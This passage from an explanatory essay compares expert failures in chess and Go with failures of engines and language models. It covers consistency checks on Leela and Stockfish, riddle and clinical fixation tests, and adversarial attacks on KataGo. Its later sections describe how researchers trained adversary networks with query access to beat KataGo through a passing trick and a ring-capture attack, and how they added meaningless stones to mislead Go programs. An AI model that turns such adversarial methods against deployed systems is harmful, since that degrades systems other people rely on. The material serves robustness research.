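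One weakness of the experiment is that a reflection changes directions as well as squares. A chunk that recorded "a pawn below and to the left of the bishop", without naming any square, would also fail to match the mirror image. Pertti Saariluoma avoided this problem by moving whole quarters of the board without reflecting them. Players recalled the moved quarters even less well than random positions. They may have ignored quarters that looked odd, so he later combined quarters from four different games and left each one in its original place. Players recalled these boards about as well as real positions. This is good evidence that location matters, but it is a slight problem for template theory, because a board made from four games should rarely fit a template.

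The loss in recall was moderate. Masters still recalled more of the reversed boards than experts did of the normal ones. Gobet and Simon accept that masters also have general concepts, such as the fork (an attack on two pieces at once). The experiment tested only memory, so it doesn't show that players misjudge a reversed position when they have time to look at it.

### Which changes leave the game the same

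To run a similar test on a machine, researchers need pairs of equivalent positions. The rules of chess limit their options, because pawns move in only one direction and castling is possible only from the king's and rooks' original squares.

| Change to the board | Equivalent if there are pawns? | Equivalent if a player can still castle? |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two sides' arrangements and the player to move | yes | yes, if castling rights are exchanged too |
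| Reflect from left to right | yes | no |
| Make both of these changes | yes | no |
| Rotate the board, or reflect it along a diagonal, without exchanging colours | no | no |

Rotating the board by 180 degrees moves a white pawn from e7, one step from becoming a queen, to d2, one of the pawns' starting squares. A left-right reflection puts an uncastled king on the d-file, where the rules don't allow it to castle.

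### Checking Leela against itself

When an engine is much stronger than any person, it is hard to tell whether its evaluation of a position is right, but even a beginner can see that two equivalent positions must have the same value. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. A tester finds a relation between inputs that guarantees a relation between the correct answers, then looks for cases where the system's answers violate it. At least one answer in each case must be wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

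They applied four checks to Leela Chess Zero, with 400 steps of search per position. Each check compared Leela's evaluations before and after a change: exchanging the colours, rotating or reflecting the board, playing a forced move (the only legal one), or playing the move Leela recommended. The evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A forced move cannot change the value of a position, and an engine's own best move should hardly change its evaluation.

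| Check | Positions | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanged colours | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Three of the checks used middlegame positions from master-level games. The rotation check needed boards without pawns, which are rare in such games, so Fluri and colleagues generated random boards with the same four pieces for each side. They also compared each board with seven transformed versions and recorded the largest difference, which makes a large difference more likely. The first row is therefore not directly comparable with the others. Still, Leela's evaluation changed by more than half the distance between a draw and a win on about 180 of the 200,000 boards (0.09%).

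Leela did best when the colours were exchanged, probably because, like AlphaZero, it orients the board towards the player to move, which makes the two versions almost the same input. Human players also did about equally well with exchanged colours, but without this reorientation, so the result probably has different causes in people and in Leela.

One of the worst failures came from a master-level game in which Black was to move. Leela recommended moving a rook to e8 and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After that move, it correctly put Black's chance at 0%, because White could force checkmate. Leela had probably not searched White's best reply deeply enough until the search began one move later. This is a failure to calculate and doesn't depend on which squares are familiar. The examples with rotated or colour-exchanged boards are closer to the human experiment, and in one of them the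 estimated chance of winning changed by 69 percentage points.

More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. With eight times as many search steps, the share of recommended moves that changed the evaluation by more than 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 6.5%. Fluri and colleagues also looked for failures by starting with boards that produced large differences and repeatedly altering them. With 1,600 search steps, this method found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling. It would hardly work if the failures were scattered at random, so they probably occur in groups of similar positions. That would make them very small blind spots in the sense used here.

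### Inconsistency without learned patterns

The conventional engine Stockfish had the same problem. Fluri and colleagues tested two versions, one that evaluates positions with a small neural network and one that uses a handwritten formula. With each version examining 81,000 positions per evaluation, exchanging the colours changed the result by more than 0.05 in about a quarter of cases. Stockfish's scale exaggerates such differences compared with Leela's, but its two versions can be compared fairly with each other. The handwritten formula has no memory of common positions to favour, so memory for patterns can't be the whole explanation.

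Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, traced much of the inconsistency to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. What the engine finds in the first lines it searches determines which later ones it can skip, and reflecting the board changes this order. The researchers modified Stockfish to consider matching moves in the same order on both boards. This eliminated 95% of the differences in randomly generated positions searched 10 half-moves deep, and about two thirds in positions from online games.

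At 20 half-moves, the same modification eliminated only 5 to 10% of the differences, although it made about half of them small. Many of the largest differences occurred when the engine had found a forced checkmate on one board but not yet on the other. Martin and colleagues found that inconsistencies were less common in realistic positions, and that in a sample of 200 such positions they always disappeared once the search was deep enough. They conclude that the inconsistency is a normal result of selective search, not a fault in the program.

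Leela searches in a different way, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But it does mean that an engine can be inconsistent even if its network isn't. Fluri and colleagues didn't report how Leela's network judges rotated boards without search, which would have shown whether the network itself is inconsistent. The Go network Leela Zero is better evidence that networks themselves can be asymmetrical, because it was more likely to pass on one rotation of a board than on the others.

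### Language models on rotated boards

Language models, which have neither a built-in board nor a search program, did far worse. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models from 2025 to evaluate 500 positions without pawns, then the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. They counted a pair as consistent if the two evaluations were within 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a bishop or knight. Grok 4.1 Fast did best, with 10.6% of pairs consistent, and DeepSeek Chat did worst, with 1.6%.

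The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.1 gave ordinary evaluations for both boards in 366 pairs, but in 352 of those pairs the two evaluations differed by more than 300 centipawns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat reported a forced checkmate on at least one board in about half of the pairs, although Stockfish had found none in any test position. Kimi K2 Turbo and Grok 4.1 Fast often gave no evaluation at all.

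Many of these errors arose before the models evaluated the position. In 1,367 of 3,000 requests about rotated boards, the six models answered without giving an evaluation, compared with 355 for the same boards before rotation. In nearly all of those 1,367 answers, the models called the position illegal, and in 818 they claimed that one side had more than one king, although every board had exactly one king of each colour. The models received each position as a string that lists the rows from Black's side to White's, so in ordinary games Black's pieces come first. Rotation reverses this, and in 444 of the 500 rotated boards White's king stood on one of the two rows where Black normally begins. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to read such strings in their usual form and misread the unusual ones.

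When Hu and colleagues replaced the string with a list of pieces and squares in ordinary English, GPT-5.1's evaluations agreed in 97.4% of pairs, compared with only 2.8% after rotation, so the models aren't simply confused by any change of wording. Part of that difference comes from the choice of positions. The wording test used positions from the first 20 half-moves of real games, when the two sides are usually close to equal and two evaluations can easily fall within 300 centipawns. The rotation test used positions from randomly played games with all the pawns removed. One side is often far ahead in these, which makes 300 centipawns a much stricter limit.

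The rotation test has other limits. In 223 of the 500 pairs, a player could castle before the rotation but not after it, so the two boards were only approximately equivalent, although Stockfish's evaluations of them differed by at most 80 centipawns. Five of the six models also answered without reasoning first, so the result is weak evidence about models that work through a position square by square.

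The tests with milder changes are more useful for comparing the models with people. In all six models, exchanging the colours changed the evaluation by more on average than reflecting the board from left to right, though the two were almost equal for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (199 and 196 centipawns). Human players showed the opposite pattern. This counts somewhat against a shared cause, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because a model must also reverse the sign of its answer after the colours are exchanged, which gives it an extra chance to make a mistake. The positions also came from random moves, and in 349 of the 500 left-right pairs a player could still castle, so these boards had few of the castled kings that probably made reflection hard for people.

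### Two stones that change nothing

In Go, a rotated or reflected board is always equivalent to the original, but players can also alter a position by adding stones that don't matter. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attacked four Go programs by adding such stones. They called a move meaningless if KataGo, with 800 visits, estimated that it changed the chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points compared with passing. They placed the stones only inside territory that one player already controlled, where even an amateur can usually see that they achieve nothing.

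The attack adds either one stone or one of each colour. It succeeds if a program that had chosen a good move now chooses one that lowers its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points. Against the networks without search, adding two stones succeeded in 92% of games for KataGo and in 96 or 97% for the other three programs. A related attack on the estimated chance of winning succeeded in at least 98% of games. Against KataGo with 50 visits per move, the attack on move choice succeeded in 68% of games and the attack on the estimate in 58%, but this test used only 19 games.

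In one Go position, Black could win a large group of white stones by playing at E1, and KataGo with 50 visits chose that move. Lan and colleagues then added a stone at B19 and another at P1, on the edges of the board. KataGo now played E11, which saved four black stones but gave up the much larger gain.

These success rates count a game as a success if the attack finds even one failure anywhere in it. Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average, and the attack tried about 128,000 of them per game when targeting KataGo's choice of move. A randomly chosen pair of meaningless stones would rarely cause a blunder. As with Leela, the failures are rare but severe. Stronger programs were also not always more robust. KataGo was by far the strongest of the four, but its estimates of who was winning were easier to upset than Leela Zero's.

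Three amateur players checked 100 of the altered positions. In 90% of cases, they quickly confirmed that the added stones were meaningless. They also recognised all of the bad moves by networks without search, and 70% of those by programs with search. However, they had seen the good move from the original position, so the test doesn't show that they would have avoided the mistakes themselves.

Lan and colleagues noticed that the programs relied too much on the most recent move. The networks receive the latest moves along with the board, and the meaningless stones were the last moves listed. When the researchers averaged the network's output over two different orders of the same moves, the attack's success rate against KataGo's network fell from 84% to 58% with one stone and from 100% to 89% with two. Move order therefore explains some of the failures, but not all.

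### One cause or several

The evidence supports the outcome in prediction 2 better than the reason given for it. These systems do judge equivalent positions differently, but each case has a more direct explanation than memory for particular squares. Stockfish considers moves in a different order, the language models misread an unusual string, and the Go programs give too much weight to the last move.

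The explanations based on input format still leave a role for frequency. Black's pieces nearly always come first in the strings that language models learn from, and the last move in a real game of Go nearly always matters. A system that learns from examples will depend on such regularities, much as chess players depend on kings being on their usual squares. But this is a weaker claim than template theory makes. Almost any theory of learning predicts some trouble when a common regularity breaks, whether or not the system stores anything like a chunk.

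A developer can make a network give a board and its left-right mirror image the same evaluation by averaging its evaluations of the two, whereas a player would have to learn the reflected patterns one by one. The average could still be wrong, since the network's evaluations of both versions can be off by the same amount.

To test whether frequency matters as the human theory implies, researchers could train two networks on the same chess games, adding the left-right mirror image of every position for one of them. With search switched off, they would then compare each network's evaluations of positions and their mirror images, using only positions where neither side can castle. If the theory carries over, the network trained without mirror images should be most inconsistent when the kings have castled on their usual side, because mirroring puts them where they rarely stand. It should be much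 more consistent when the kings are still in the centre.

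## When a familiar solution hides a better one

Reversing a board removes patterns the player knows. Prediction 3 concerns the opposite case, where the player recognises a pattern and the familiar solution it brings to mind keeps them from seeing a better one. Psychologists have tested this on people by removing the familiar solution and changing as little else as possible.

### Water jars

The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated the effect in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives an example with jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, where the task is to measure out exactly 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). Luchins's participants practised one such method on five problems, then were given problems that also had a shortcut. With jars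 of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, for instance, the long method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but 23 − 3 is much quicker.

*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) describes an experiment in which Luchins gave participants five practice problems to solve with a long method. More than 80% of them kept using that method on later problems where a shorter one also worked. Luchins then gave them a problem that only the short method could solve, and 64% failed it. In a control group that had skipped the practice problems, only 5% failed. Participants had two and a half minutes, so some may have run out of time while retrying the long method.

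### A mate in five that hides a mate in three

Luchins's participants had learned their method minutes earlier. To find out whether the effect also catches people with years of knowledge, Bilalić and colleagues gave chess players a position with two forced wins. Both begin with a queen check on e6, which drives the black king into the corner at h8. One of them is the smothered mate, a sequence that most players learn when young:

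1. White's knight gives check on f7, and the king steps back to g8.
2. The knight moves to h6, which gives check from both the knight and the queen behind it. The king returns to h8.
3. White sacrifices the queen on g8. The knight guards that square, so the king can't capture and a black rook has to.
4. The knight returns to f7 with checkmate, because Black's own pieces now block the king's escape.

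The smothered mate takes five moves, counting the first check. White can win in three by moving the queen to h6 right after that check, after which Black cannot prevent mate on the next move. For the control problem, the researchers moved one black bishop from c6 to h5, where it guards f7. This rules out the smothered mate but not the shorter win.

The stronger players had unlimited time to find the shortest win and thought aloud as they searched. Those who missed the three-move mate then tried the control problem. Weaker players saw only the control, so their results show how hard the three-move mate is to find without the familiar solution as a distraction.

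| Players | Found the shorter win with smothered mate available | Found it with smothered mate ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 6 grandmasters | 100% | not tested |
| 6 international masters | 50% | 100% |
| 11 masters | 18% | 100% |
| 11 candidate masters (rated about 2000 to 2200) | 0% | 100% |
| 8 class A players | not tested | 63% |
| 8 class B players | not tested | 13% |
| 8 class C players | not tested | 0% |

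With the distraction, international masters performed about as well as class A players did without it. Likewise, masters performed at about the level of class B players, and candidate masters at about the level of class C players. The two groups in each comparison are about 600 rating points, or three standard deviations, apart. By the Elo formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent would score about 0.03 points per game.

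The groups were small, and the size of a gap can't be measured from two scores of zero. A second experiment gives better support for the figure of three standard deviations. Thirty-six other strong players had five minutes to find the best move in each of four more ordinary positions. In one of them, a knight check wins material, but a queen sacrifice forces mate. International masters and grandmasters found the best move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. With the familiar move disabled, class A, B and C players scored 91%, 66% and 47%. The three-standard-deviation figure describes performance on problems like these, not over a whole game.

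In the first experiment, every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed gave up after a median of 8 or 9 seconds, about as long as the successful players needed, so they hadn't simply made less effort. Twelve other experts who saw both solutions predicted that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one, but none did.

The strongest players were less affected, though probably not immune. All six grandmasters found the shorter mate, but a curve fitted to the results of all the stronger players puts a 2550-rated grandmaster's chance of finding it at only 64%. The strongest players did better partly because the better move was familiar to them too. In the second experiment, international masters and grandmasters saw it immediately in half of cases, compared with 9% for candidate masters. Among the cases where players didn't see it immediately,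 international masters and grandmasters found it later in 11 of 12, and candidate masters in 11 of 32.

Template theory can explain both results because more experience makes the usual solution come to mind faster but also adds finer distinctions and more alternatives. A theory that allows for either outcome is harder to refute, and this one doesn't predict whether a stronger network should be more or less prone to the effect than a weaker one.

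A familiar objection can also make players miss a good move. In a third experiment, 12 players saw three positions from an opening in which they specialised. A standard plan worked in the first position but failed in the second, because a bishop stood on a different square. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but a knight had moved and the plan worked again. Four of the five grandmasters found this solution, and none of the seven other players did. Most players mentioned the plan but dismissed it.

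### Where the players looked

*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet) describes an eye-tracking study with two new groups of candidate masters. One group saw the smothered-mate position and the other saw the control. Three squares (f7, g8 and g5) matter only for the smothered mate, and four (b2, g7, h6 and h7) matter only for the shorter win, so the researchers could measure how much attention the players gave each solution.

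Nobody in the first group found the shorter win. These players said they were searching for alternatives, but they kept looking mostly at the smothered-mate squares. Everyone in the control group found the shorter win. They divided their attention evenly at first, then shifted it to the squares that mattered for that win shortly before they announced the answer.

The distraction also continued after its cause was removed. Players who had first seen the smothered-mate position took 78 seconds to solve the control problem, while equally strong players who had not seen that position took 37.

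This fits CHREST, in which the patterns already recognised help determine where the program looks next. A chess network processes the whole board at once, so it has no direct equivalent of eye movements, but tree search does, because it keeps returning to moves to which the policy head gives high probabilities.

### When the familiar move is a blunder

In all of these experiments, the familiar move was good but not the best. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested what happens when the familiar move is bad. They tracked the eyes of 17 experts, with an average rating of 2223, and 17 unrated club players. Each of four positions seemed to offer a well-known checkmate in one corner, but a black piece prevented it. The best move was elsewhere on the board.

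In one position, the familiar move was still useful to White, and eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 club players chose it. In the other three positions it was a blunder, and no expert played it in 51 attempts. Most club players also avoided it.

The experts' eyes reached the critical corner within 0.4 seconds on average, so the familiar idea evidently came to mind early in both kinds of position. Players gradually looked elsewhere when the familiar move was a blunder, but those who chose it when it was merely second-best kept looking at that corner. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that players get feedback from a blunder when they work out what happens next and see that the move fails, which gives them a reason to keep searching that they don't get from a useful move.

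The contrast rests on one position where the familiar move was useful and three where it was bad. Players always saw the useful case first, so they may have grown suspicious of corner attacks by the time they reached the others. Experts' checks can also fail, since two of the eight who chose the useful move had not ruled out that it led to checkmate. Still, none in 51 is a clear result, and it limits what the Einstellung effect can explain about machines.

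A strong program that plays a move that loses the game outright is making an error that these experts did not make. A human expert who thinks of a losing move usually notices the refutation. A program plays such a move only if its check also fails, either because the search never reaches the refutation or because the value head misjudges the resulting position. The human effect alone therefore doesn't explain KataGo's defeats by weak opponents well. It better fits the chess network that Sandmann and colleagues studied, which passed over winning sacrifices for quiet moves. Shifting one piece so that the quiet move no longer works, as in the human control, would test whether the same effect is present in the network.

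### Moves that players never consider

Pertti Saariluoma, whose problems inspired the smothered-mate study, used the term "apperception" for the way a player decides what a position is about before calculating. A player who makes an error of apperception may calculate well but never consider the line that matters.

Bilalić and colleagues describe two of Saariluoma's experiments from 1990. In one, players first solved four problems by smothered mate, and 10 of 12 then missed two shorter wins in the next position. After practising one of those shorter wins, they found it when the position returned, but still overlooked the other. In the second experiment, one group of six players chose the best solution 11% of the time and a familiar, inferior one 67%. Saariluoma moved one piece to disable the familiar solution for a matched group of six, and they chose the best one 69% of the time. Most of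 these players were weaker than candidate masters, and he had asked them to find a mate as fast as possible, which probably made the effect larger.

Chess trainers have described other characteristic errors, mainly from examples in games. Nikolai Krogius, a Soviet grandmaster and psychologist, wrote about the "retained image", where a player calculating several moves ahead may forget that a piece has left its square and keep treating it as a defender or an obstacle. A language model that works out the position from a list of moves could make the same mistake, but a network that receives a complete new board for each position should not, because it has no old board to carry over.

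Trainers also warn that players overlook backward moves, especially long retreats by a queen or bishop. Chunking theory could plausibly explain this, since attacks usually go forward and few familiar patterns would suggest a retreat. But examples of missed retreats can't show that players miss them more often than equally difficult forward moves. Researchers could use a large database of games to compare how often players miss forward and backward moves that gain the same number of centipawns. Until someone does, the claim rests on the observations of experienced teachers rather than on experiments.

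### Red herrings and practice problems for language models

Language models learn strong associations from text, so psychologists' tests of fixation are easy to adapt to them. An early attempt used the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which contestants sort 16 clues into four groups of four. The show's writers include red herrings, such as "Churchill", "Marx" and "Castro", which appear in the same puzzle but belong to different groups.

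Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, tested GPT-4, then among the strongest models, on 494 of these walls. It solved at most seven, while the show's contestants solved 285. The researchers then swapped groups between walls at random, which broke up most of the deliberate traps, and GPT-4 solved up to 68.

That increase is good evidence that the red herrings hurt GPT-4's performance. But GPT-4 still failed at least 86% of the altered walls, so most of its difficulty had other causes. Some groups need detailed knowledge of British culture, and the model sometimes invented clues. Nobody tested people on the altered walls, so we can't tell whether the red herrings hurt GPT-4 more than the contestants. The result is also old, so it is weak evidence about current models.

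Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) followed Luchins's design more closely in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* They gave three models sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the repeated 7 allows a shortcut, and sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, which lack this shortcut. If practice with the longer method creates a mental set, models should afterwards do worse on the shortcut problems or take more steps to solve them.

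Across 12 comparisons of scores with and without earlier examples, the examples raised the score in eight, left it unchanged in three and lowered it in one. They never increased the number of steps. Haq and colleagues nevertheless infer a mental set, because models instructed to reason step by step took three steps where people typically need one. But the models took three steps with or without the examples, so the instruction explains this better. Each condition also had only six problems, so a single answer changes a score by 17 percentage points. The study is weak evidence for a mental set and, if anything, suggests that these models benefited from the examples.

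A better way to induce and measure a mental set is to show a model one working solution and count how often it repeats that approach when others are possible. *Pigeonholing* (2026) uses this design on five programming problems.

### Famous puzzles without the trick

Training a language model is more like a chess player's years of study than like Luchins's five practice problems. A famous puzzle may appear in the training text many times, nearly always with the same answer. Researchers can change a detail so that the usual answer is wrong and see whether the model gives it anyway. This test resembles Sheridan and Reingold's blunder problems more than the smothered mate, because the familiar answer is wrong and checking it would reveal the mistake.

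*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) made 149 variants of 25 classic logic puzzles and found models reproducing stock solutions that no longer fitted. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) made famous puzzles trivial with small edits. On an edited version of the puzzle about opening and closing a row of lockers, Gemini still gave the original answer, 10. However, the people who wrote these "unpuzzles" were told to check that large models got them wrong, so the collection shows that such failures happened but exaggerates how common they were.

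*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) pairs 30 riddles with altered versions. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the answer needs no trick. Nine models answered every item ten times, and 100 people answered six items each.

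| | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick that wasn't there. Fascendini and colleagues also measured how well the models had memorised each original riddle by giving them the first 40% of the text and asking for the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (its odds were 1.43 times as high) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (0.76 times as high). This is some of the most direct evidence for prediction 3 in language models, because it links the errors to familiarity with particular riddles.

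The human comparison is less convincing than it looks in the table. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, which removed only eight of 600. Most participants therefore had no familiar answer to suppress. To compare fixation fairly, researchers would have to teach people the original riddles first, or choose people who know them well. The models also answered without extended reasoning and had to explain themselves in one sentence, so their answers are closer to first impressions than considered answers.

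*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) instead disguised classic probability problems but kept their structure, so the usual reasoning still applied. Average performance fell by more than 20%, and models that did not reason step by step did worst. These errors show a failure to recognise a familiar problem, which isn't the Einstellung effect. But one problem did change the structure so that switching, the classic answer, was wrong, and several models still recommended it.

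### A familiar diagnosis

Doctors also rely on common patterns, and a patient who looks typical may have an unusual detail that changes what the doctor should do. *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions written around such details. In one question, a lethargic patient takes two drugs that make bleeding more likely, which would normally suggest a brain haemorrhage. But the patient has an invented condition and was born without a brain. GPT-4o chose to treat the supposed bleeding, while the correct answer was to obtain more history.

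Five physicians averaged 66% on these questions, while the best models of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, scored 50% and 48%. A year later, *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models at their highest reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%, and three others, including GPT-5.1, did about as well as the physicians. Models without reasoning still did poorly.

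Shidara and colleagues also looked at the 20 questions most physicians had missed. Claude Opus 4.1 was reliably right on 55% of them and reliably wrong on 25%. They take this as a sign that the best models may be less prone to fixation than people. But the physicians were bound to score low on questions chosen because most of them had missed them, and they would have had the advantage if the questions had been chosen from Claude's mistakes instead. The questions had also been public since early 2025, so later models may have seen some of them in training. Without a control version of each question, a wrong answer could come from poor medical reasoning as easily as from a misleading pattern.

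*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did use controls. Each of its 5,383 pairs contains an ordinary case and a "trap" version in which a few decisive symptoms point to a different disease. The main measure is how often a model that correctly diagnosed the ordinary case gives the same diagnosis for the trap.

| | Ordinary case correct | Same diagnosis repeated for the trap | Both cases correct |
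|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 11.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 12.4% |

The middle column counts only pairs whose ordinary case the model got right. GPT-5 gave the old diagnosis for about 52% of these traps, the new one for 29% and something else for 19%. In more than 35% of the GPT-5 errors that Chen and colleagues analysed, the model ignored the decisive symptoms altogether, much as the chess players neglected the squares they needed. Greater skill reduced the effect among chess players, but the two models with the best scores on ordinary cases both repeated the old diagnosis for more than half of the traps, more often than several weaker models.

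Familiarity probably didn't cause all of these errors. Chen and colleagues selected cases in which the two diseases were almost equally probable, so the original diagnosis was not much more common than its rival. Most of the text also stayed the same and may still have supported the original diagnosis. A language model wrote the traps, though four physicians who checked 1,500 pairs approved 96% of them. No physicians took the test, so we don't know how many of the traps a doctor would have fallen for.

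Newer reasoning models have largely caught up with physicians on mARC-QA, where their predecessors did badly, but GPT-5's results on the paired cases show that models that reason before answering still fail on some altered problems. It is harder to judge from the riddles how much reasoning helps, because they tested models as recent as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning switched off. Even without reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped looking for a trick on most of the altered riddles, while every other model kept looking for one on more than a third of its attempts.

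Chess experts were most vulnerable when the familiar solution worked but a better one existed. The puzzles and clinical questions rarely test this, because the familiar answer is wrong in nearly all of them. A closer test would give models problems with both a familiar solution and a better one, such as a programming task where the familiar program is correct but much slower than necessary, along with matched versions in which the familiar solution fails. A model that checks its work might catch a wrong diagnosis but still settle for the slower program, because that program would pass the check.

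## How weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs

In most of the failures described so far, a system got one puzzle wrong or lost part of its usual strength, but KataGo lost whole games to a program that beginners can beat. Those games are the main evidence on the predictions that systems confidently misjudge positions with familiar parts in a rare overall arrangement (prediction 4) and that systems with similar training share failures (prediction 7).

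### Liberties, eyes and dead stones

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. Adjacent stones of one colour along the lines form a chain, and the empty points directly beside the chain are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and a chain of two there has six. A player captures an opponent's chain by filling its last liberty, and the whole chain is removed from the board.

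An empty point surrounded by a group is an eye. The opponent can't play there unless the move fills the group's last liberty and captures it. A group with two separate eyes is alive, meaning it can't be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both eyes at once. A group is dead if it can't make two eyes, escape or capture the stones around it, although it may stay on the board until the end of the game. When two neighbouring, opposing groups both lack two eyes, the players race to fill the liberties of each other's group, and the group with more liberties usually survives.

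Good players rarely play these fights out, because both sides can see the result. Long before a group loses its last liberty, they therefore have to judge whether it will live. KataGo makes this judgement very well in ordinary games.

### Training an opponent against one victim

Wang and colleagues trained a new network, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary started with random weights and therefore no knowledge of Go. Unlike in self-play, they trained it only on its own moves, because they wanted it to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

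When the adversary's search reaches a position where KataGo would move, it takes a move from KataGo's own policy network, whereas ordinary tree search would assume that KataGo plays like the adversary. An attacker must therefore be able to run KataGo on any position, which is easy because the program is free, but doesn't need to read its weights. The adversary starts as a randomly initialized network, which would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn very slowly, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weaker version. Whenever the adversary was winning often enough, they switched to later versions of KataGo and gave KataGo more search.

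Training the final adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Using 600 visits per move, the adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo using 4,096 visits per move, and all 1,000 games against KataGo's network without search.

### The passing trick

An earlier adversary relied on how Go games end and are scored more than on capturing stones. A game ends when both players pass in succession. Under the rules used in these games, players get points for their stones on the board and for empty areas that border only their own stones. People normally agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules, scoring is automatic, and dead stones are removed only from territory that is provably safe.

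With only 0.13% of KataGo's training budget, Wang and colleagues produced an adversary that won 1,047 of 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. In these wins, the adversary held one corner and left scattered, hopeless stones in KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo passed without capturing them. The adversary then passed too, and KataGo got no points for the empty areas that those stones touched.

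The researchers had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play, and it had trained under the rules used in these games as often as under any others. This suggests that it didn't lose by following human etiquette under rules that don't allow for it. In a further 250 games, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, and predicted an average winning margin of 134 points. It won 1.2% of those games, and at that point it was usually one move away from losing by about 86 points. The adversary's network predicted the results almost perfectly, so networks of this type can learn to judge such positions. KataGo had probably trained on very few of them.

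Wang and colleagues easily fixed this weakness by adding a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it still had moves to make outside its own safe territory. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. They trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it learned the cyclic attack, which doesn't use the passing trick and also beats KataGo without the patch.

The second adversary also used a different attack before it turned to rings. After about 220 million training steps, it was luring KataGo's network into building large groups that were almost out of liberties. KataGo often filled one of its own last two liberties to keep two groups connected, and then lost both. Most of these groups were not rings, and the method almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps onwards, the adversary relied mainly on rings, and later in training the ring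 attack also began to work against KataGo with search.

### A ring forms and falls

A member of the team, the 6-dan amateur Kellin Pelrine, analysed a typical game. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. As Pelrine, in *Game analysis*, describes it, the adversary played poor moves from the start, and KataGo put its own chance of winning above 90% by move 9. The game then went as follows:

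1. At move 20, White began to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards these stones were dead. Elsewhere, White stayed close to the edges and left the centre to Black.
2. At move 74, White began to use the dead stones to set up an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves, Black's stones linked up around them until they formed a ring, and White gradually closed in on the ring from outside.
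3. Until move 189, Black could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move.
4. Black played elsewhere at move 189, and the ring could no longer escape. The game lasted another 109 moves, but Black had no chance of recovering.

In most of its games against the adversary, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% almost until the end. The estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture, too late to prevent it. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less confident.

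The adversary's success depends almost entirely on this one capture. *Cyclic attack*, the team's online collection of games, shows ten games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight by between 47.5 and 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. The team's expert also studied ten of the adversary's losses and found a complete or nearly complete ring in every one. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on the next turn but let KataGo escape. In the other six, KataGo broke out, usually with moves that would also make sense for a player simply finishing off a won game. A win for KataGo is therefore weak evidence that it detected the danger.

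In the earlier toy calculation, q is the share of games in which the troublesome configuration appears, and the adversary has learned to raise it. Large rings are very rare in ordinary play, but the adversary produces one in nearly every game.

### Novices can beat the adversary, and an expert can copy it

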